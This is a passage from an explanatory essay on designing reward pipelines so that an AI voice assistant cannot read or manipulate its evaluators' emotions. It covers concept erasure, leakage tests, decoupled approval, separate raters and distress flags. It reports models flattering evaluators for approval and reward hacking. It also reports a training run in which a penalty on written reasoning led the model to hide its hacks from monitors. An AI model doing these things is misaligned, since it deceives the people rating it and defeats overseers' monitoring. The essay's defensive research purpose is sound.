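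*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much LEACE leaves behind in image models. It used AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen member of one group higher than a randomly chosen member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows average results for four models that processed photographs of faces, across 85 combinations of a trait to erase and a trait to keep.

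| Classifier trained after erasure | AUROC for the erased trait |
|---|---|
| Linear, tested on the data used to fit the eraser | 0.5 |
| Linear, tested on new data | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network, tested on new data | 0.863–0.903 |

A developer who ran only the first test would have thought that the erasure was perfect.

The method has another problem when the erased trait is related to the task. For example, an assistant needs to detect whether its last answer failed, and people are more often frustrated when it did. He and colleagues prove that in such cases, if the task remains linearly predictable after linear erasure, the averages for people with and without the trait can't be equal both overall and within each task group.

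One test used chest X-rays, with the aim of detecting a collapsed lung after erasing signs of a chest tube, which indicates earlier treatment. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a collapsed lung. LEACE lowered the AUROC of a linear test for collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731. A modified version, which equalises the averages separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung, kept it at 0.865. Neither version hid the tube well. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the AUROC for detecting it fell only from 0.870 to about 0.77. An equivalent method for an assistant would erase what the voice reveals about frustration among users whose problems are equally unsolved.

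Nonlinear erasers also target nonlinear traces of a trait. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train one network to produce a cleaned vector and another to rebuild the original from the cleaned vector and the trait's label. A penalty discourages any statistical dependence between the cleaned vector and the trait. The second network gets the label separately, so the cleaned vector doesn't need to contain it.

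After this erasure was applied to vectors from short biographies, a classifier trained on them identified the person's gender about 56% of the time, close to chance. A second classifier picked the person's profession from 28 options about 74% of the time, compared with 61% after the best earlier method at a similar level of erasure. But the theoretical guarantee assumes that the erased trait is independent of everything worth keeping, and an evaluator's frustration with a wrong answer is related to the fact that the answer was wrong.

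These experiments erased gender or race, which are visible attributes, so they are only indirect evidence about affect. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) studied emotion itself in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, and found neurons in three open models that responded to particular emotions. Switching off the neurons for one emotion made the model much worse at recognising that emotion but mostly left its recognition of other emotions intact. This suggests that developers can target affect fairly precisely, but a model that no longer names an emotion correctly may still contain information about it.

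If the eraser is applied only to the audio encoder's output, the language model can still infer the speaker's feelings from the words. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found that language models represent the emotions in a text in a fairly compact part of their internal activity, with a similar structure across five languages. Erasing that part might hide the evaluator's mood more thoroughly, but it could also damage the model's understanding of a complaint. Further training can also move the emotional information to directions the eraser doesn't cover, so developers would have to refit and recheck the eraser as training proceeds.

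### Checking what a filter leaves behind

The basic check is to train a new classifier on the filtered data and see whether it can still recover the evaluator's feelings. An existing classifier may fail only because the filtered data differ from its training data. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) tested a soft filter that shrinks parts of a model's activity without deleting them. Newly trained classifiers were right 89.3% of the time before and after filtering, because they could give the shrunken parts more weight.

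The voice-anonymisation competition applied this principle to identity but not emotion. Tomashenko and colleagues retrained the speaker-recognition software on anonymised speech, while the emotion classifier was trained only on original recordings. This was reasonable for a contest about keeping emotion usable, but a low emotion score wouldn't show that emotion had been removed from the speech.

A check suited to evaluators would have five steps:

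1. Record conversations and have people privately report their mood and rate the assistant after each one.
2. Divide the people into three groups, and use one to fit the filter, another to train classifiers and the last to test them.
3. Give the classifiers everything the assistant would receive, including the transcript and any timing information.
4. Try several kinds of classifier and report the most successful. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (2025) likewise measures privacy by the lowest error rate that any attacker achieves.
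5. Repeat the test separately for conversations in which the assistant solved the problem and those in which it didn't.

The third step matters because two signals that look harmless separately can reveal emotion together. Suppose people raise their voices equally often when delighted by a success and when furious about a failure. Loudness alone then doesn't distinguish pleasure from anger, but loudness combined with a transcript does.

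The classifiers should predict ratings as well as moods, because a filter could hide every emotion on the standard list and still let through a hesitation that tends to come before a low score.

### Words, pauses and typing

Any filter that lets people communicate with the assistant will let some emotion through. "This is the third time I've asked" expresses annoyance but also contains information the assistant needs. Another program could rewrite the message as "The previous two answers did not solve the problem", but a rewrite can lose details or change the request. *Emotionless* proposed filtering the content of speech as a later addition to its voice conversion, so that sentiment analysis could not recover the emotion.

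Timing can reveal a speaker's feelings even when the words are neutral. A live system may detect that someone waited three seconds before saying "fine", or interrupted the assistant halfway through a sentence. The developer can hold each turn until the speaker has finished, then remove time stamps and filler words before the model receives it. This slows the conversation, and users can't stop a long answer by talking over it unless a separate program handles interruptions.

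Typing can also reveal emotion, through deleted words, sudden capitals and the gaps between messages. An interface that transmits text only when the user presses "send" hides the deletions and the typing rhythm. It can also correct misspellings and standardise punctuation. The length of the conversation is still available to the model and may predict a tired evaluator's score.

A realistic aim is to give the model what evaluators chose to say and withhold what they revealed unintentionally. Evaluators can decide whether to write that they are annoyed, but they have much less control over whether their voice sounds strained.

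### Changing who rates, and when

If a second person rates the conversation, the speaker's mood no longer directly affects the score. A sigh may still show that the speaker is frustrated, but not how a rater who reads the conversation the next day will feel. The assistant also gains less by cheering the speaker up.

The speaker's feelings can still influence a separate rater. A rater who hears an upset caller may sympathise and prefer a soothing reply, and a grateful "thank you, you're wonderful" may make the assistant look better than it was. Developers can reduce both effects by giving raters a transcript that stops at the reply they are judging. Flattery in that reply can still please a rater, though probably less than if it were addressed to them. The main drawback, besides the cost of paying a second person, is that the rater may not know whether the answer met the speaker's needs.

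The original evaluator could instead rate later, when the mood has passed. This weakens both reading and steering to the extent that the evaluator's feelings have faded. But the evaluator may forget the details or never return, and a lasting good impression of a flattering assistant would survive the delay. The evaluator shouldn't talk to the assistant again before rating, since that would bring back the incentive for delayed steering.

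Delaying feedback is more useful if the evaluator learns in the meantime how the advice turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave evaluators a simulation of the outcome before asking for their judgement. Someone who liked hearing that a laptop would run a certain program might learn from the simulation that it doesn't. In three advice-giving tasks and experiments with people, training on this feedback served users' interests significantly better than training on immediate feedback, and users remained highly satisfied.

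A simulation that takes a few seconds can expose mistakes that a soothing reply concealed, which a real delay alone wouldn't do, but it doesn't give the evaluator's mood time to fade. Liang and colleagues note that a simple simulation may be inadequate where consequences unfold through many stages.

### Rating an answer the evaluator didn't receive

Decoupled approval separates the answer that affects the evaluator from the answer that gets the credit. The agent carries out one action, while the evaluator judges another that the agent generated separately for the same situation. Uesato and colleagues (2020) developed the method in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* for agents that can interfere with their own feedback.

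Under decoupled approval, a voice assistant could write two replies independently, play one to the evaluator and have the evaluator rate the other. Suppose half of its replies contain a compliment, and hearing a compliment adds 0.1 to the next score the evaluator gives. With ordinary ratings, the evaluator rates the reply they heard, so replies with compliments score an extra 0.1. With decoupled approval, rated replies score an extra 0.05 on average whether or not they contain a compliment, because half of the replies played to the evaluator contain one. Training therefore doesn't favour compliments for their effect on the evaluator's mood.

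This method works only if the evaluator's mood raises the scores of all rated replies equally. The evaluator must read the second reply to rate it, so a compliment in that reply can still influence them. The method also doesn't prevent the assistant from inferring the evaluator's emotions, because it writes both replies after hearing their voice. A frustrated evaluator may still prefer the reply that plays down a mistake.

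Uesato and colleagues compared decoupled approval with ordinary reinforcement learning, with approval for the action the agent had just taken, and with a penalty based on a trained tampering detector. They used simulated agents and a program that supplied the approval, so their experiments don't show how well the method would work when a person's mood affects their approval.

### Keeping reactions out of the reward

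A developer can also decide never to compute a reward from smiles, sighs or heart rate. This removes the direct incentive to provoke such reactions. The rule works only if it also covers indirect uses, such as choosing training conversations by the user's tone or giving the reward model recordings of these reactions.

Under the rule, the developer gives up a cheap and sometimes useful source of feedback, such as the mouse movements in the study by Chang and colleagues. Much of the risk also remains, because an evaluator who feels better may still tap a thumbs-up.

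| Design | Effect on reading | Effect on steering |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Weakens it, but words still leak | None |
| Different rater | Weakens it | Weakens it, except for flattery that also pleases the rater |
| Later rating by the same person | Weakens it if the mood has passed | Weakens it if the effect has faded |
| Decoupled approval | None | Removes the gain from the reply played, but not from flattery in the rated reply |
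| No reactions in the reward | None if the evaluator still gives scores | Removes the direct reward for provoking smiles |

Having someone other than the speaker rate the responses addresses more of the problem than any other single change. It works well with an input filter, because the filter hides the speaker's feelings from the model and the separate rater makes those feelings less relevant to the reward.

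### Letting serious distress through

A filter that hides annoyance from an assistant will also hide despair. But sending the assistant the unfiltered voice doesn't guarantee a good response, since the systems Bartelds and colleagues tested hung up on a crying caller. It is better to use a separate detector that receives the unfiltered voice and produces a single flag when someone may be in serious distress.

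Information theory gives an upper limit on what such a flag can reveal. A yes-or-no signal that says "yes" with probability p carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. A flag that fires on 1% of turns therefore carries at most 0.08 bits a turn. A signal that perfectly distinguishes calm from frustrated evaluators carries 0.88 bits when 30% of them are frustrated, about eleven times as much.

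The flag would also do little to help a model seeking approval. With the approval rates in the earlier example, perfect knowledge of frustration raised the average reward by 0.12, while a flag that fired on 1% of turns could raise it by at most 0.004.

These are averages, and a rare flag is very informative when it fires. Experiments by Williams and colleagues showed that a model can learn to exploit even a small group of users, so developers should exclude flagged conversations from approval-based training. They could also limit the flag to one per call, because 50 separate flags could together carry up to 4 bits.

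The detector also needs protection from the same incentives. If its developer trained it on user ratings, it could learn to flag calls in which users would enjoy sympathy. The developer should instead train it on cases in which trained people judged whether the caller needed help. The assistant doesn't have to receive the flag, which can trigger a fixed message or a transfer to a person.

An assistant that receives only the flag can't respond to milder feelings, such as by slowing down for someone who sounds slightly confused, unless the user asks or presses a button. A voice-based detector may also count as emotion recognition under EU law, so a help button is safer for paid evaluators.

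### Why penalising mentions of mood doesn't work

Penalising the model when its written reasoning mentions the evaluator's mood, instead of using these measures, can go wrong. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) illustrates the risk with a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking reached the model's written reasoning.

Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention hacking less.

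The same could happen with an evaluator's mood. If frustrated evaluators still approve more of soothing replies, the model gets the most reward by soothing them without writing that they sound frustrated. The penalty would remove the written evidence that the model is inferring their mood, but not its incentive to do so.

Written reasoning is more useful for detecting the problem. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that a second language model could detect reward hacking in programming tasks far better by reading the first model's reasoning than by looking only at its actions and outputs. Adding this monitor to the reward also helped when optimisation was light.

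A model's reasoning can become less informative even when training doesn't target it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports that models' reasoning became harder to monitor on two training tasks even when the reward depended only on the task, and that pressure from a monitor made this worse. Developers can therefore treat a mention of the evaluator's mood as a warning, but the mood may still be influencing a model that doesn't mention it.

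### A rating study for a voice assistant

Suppose a company wants 6,000 comparisons between replies to train a voice assistant that explains household bills. It hires 300 callers to make 2,000 calls and 60 other people to rate the replies. The numbers are invented, but the procedure could work at other sizes.

During a call, one program transcribes each completed turn and removes filler words and time stamps. Another reads the text to the assistant in the same neutral voice for every caller. The assistant receives no video or body signals. The callers are paid, so the study uses a help button instead of analysing their voices for distress. The company discards any call in which someone presses the button.

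The company picks three turns at random from each call. For each turn, the assistant writes two extra replies that the caller never hears. The next day, a rater reads the conversation up to that turn and compares the two replies. The rater can see the bill and a list of points that a complete answer should contain, which makes it easier to notice if a reply leaves out bad news. If the caller has to act on the advice, the rater also learns what would happen next, for example whether the payment would arrive in time.

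The reward model is trained only on these comparisons and receives only text. It gets no information about the caller's voice or whether the caller later said thanks or called again.

The company checks the filter before training begins. After each call, callers privately report whether they felt calm or frustrated and score the assistant. The company uses these answers only for the check. It trains classifiers to predict frustration using calls from some callers, then tests them on 500 calls from 75 others. If callers were frustrated in 30% of the test calls, a classifier that does no better than chance would usually have an AUROC between about 0.44 and 0.56. The actual range would be somewhat wider because calls from the same person aren't independent.

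The company should compare the result with a classifier's score from the words alone. Suppose a classifier scores 0.60 from a cleaned transcript and 0.68 from everything the assistant receives. The difference would suggest that something other than the words is leaking information, perhaps because the synthetic voice reproduces the caller's pauses. If both scores were 0.60, the remaining information would probably come from what callers said.

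The added cost is mostly the raters' time. At four minutes each, 6,000 comparisons take 400 hours, while callers tapping a preference in five seconds could finish in about eight hours. The company could save money by using the full procedure for only some of the training data, but using ordinary live ratings for the rest would restore part of the incentive.

To test whether the precautions make a difference, researchers could train a second, unreleased copy of the assistant on live ratings from callers whose real voices it hears. Paired tests with calm and upset voices would show whether that copy had learned to read its evaluators more than the protected copy had. Researchers would need a separate measure of steering, such as how often each copy gives unearned compliments.

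The protected assistant also needs testing with real voices if the finished product will receive them. During this study it won't have been rewarded for exploiting a caller's tone, but it may have learned to respond to tone in earlier training.

The company can still teach the assistant to use tone well. It could hire actors to record calls in which the right response depends on the caller's voice, such as one where a frightened customer asks for a bank transfer. The assistant would be rewarded for making the right safety check, and the actors wouldn't rate its responses.
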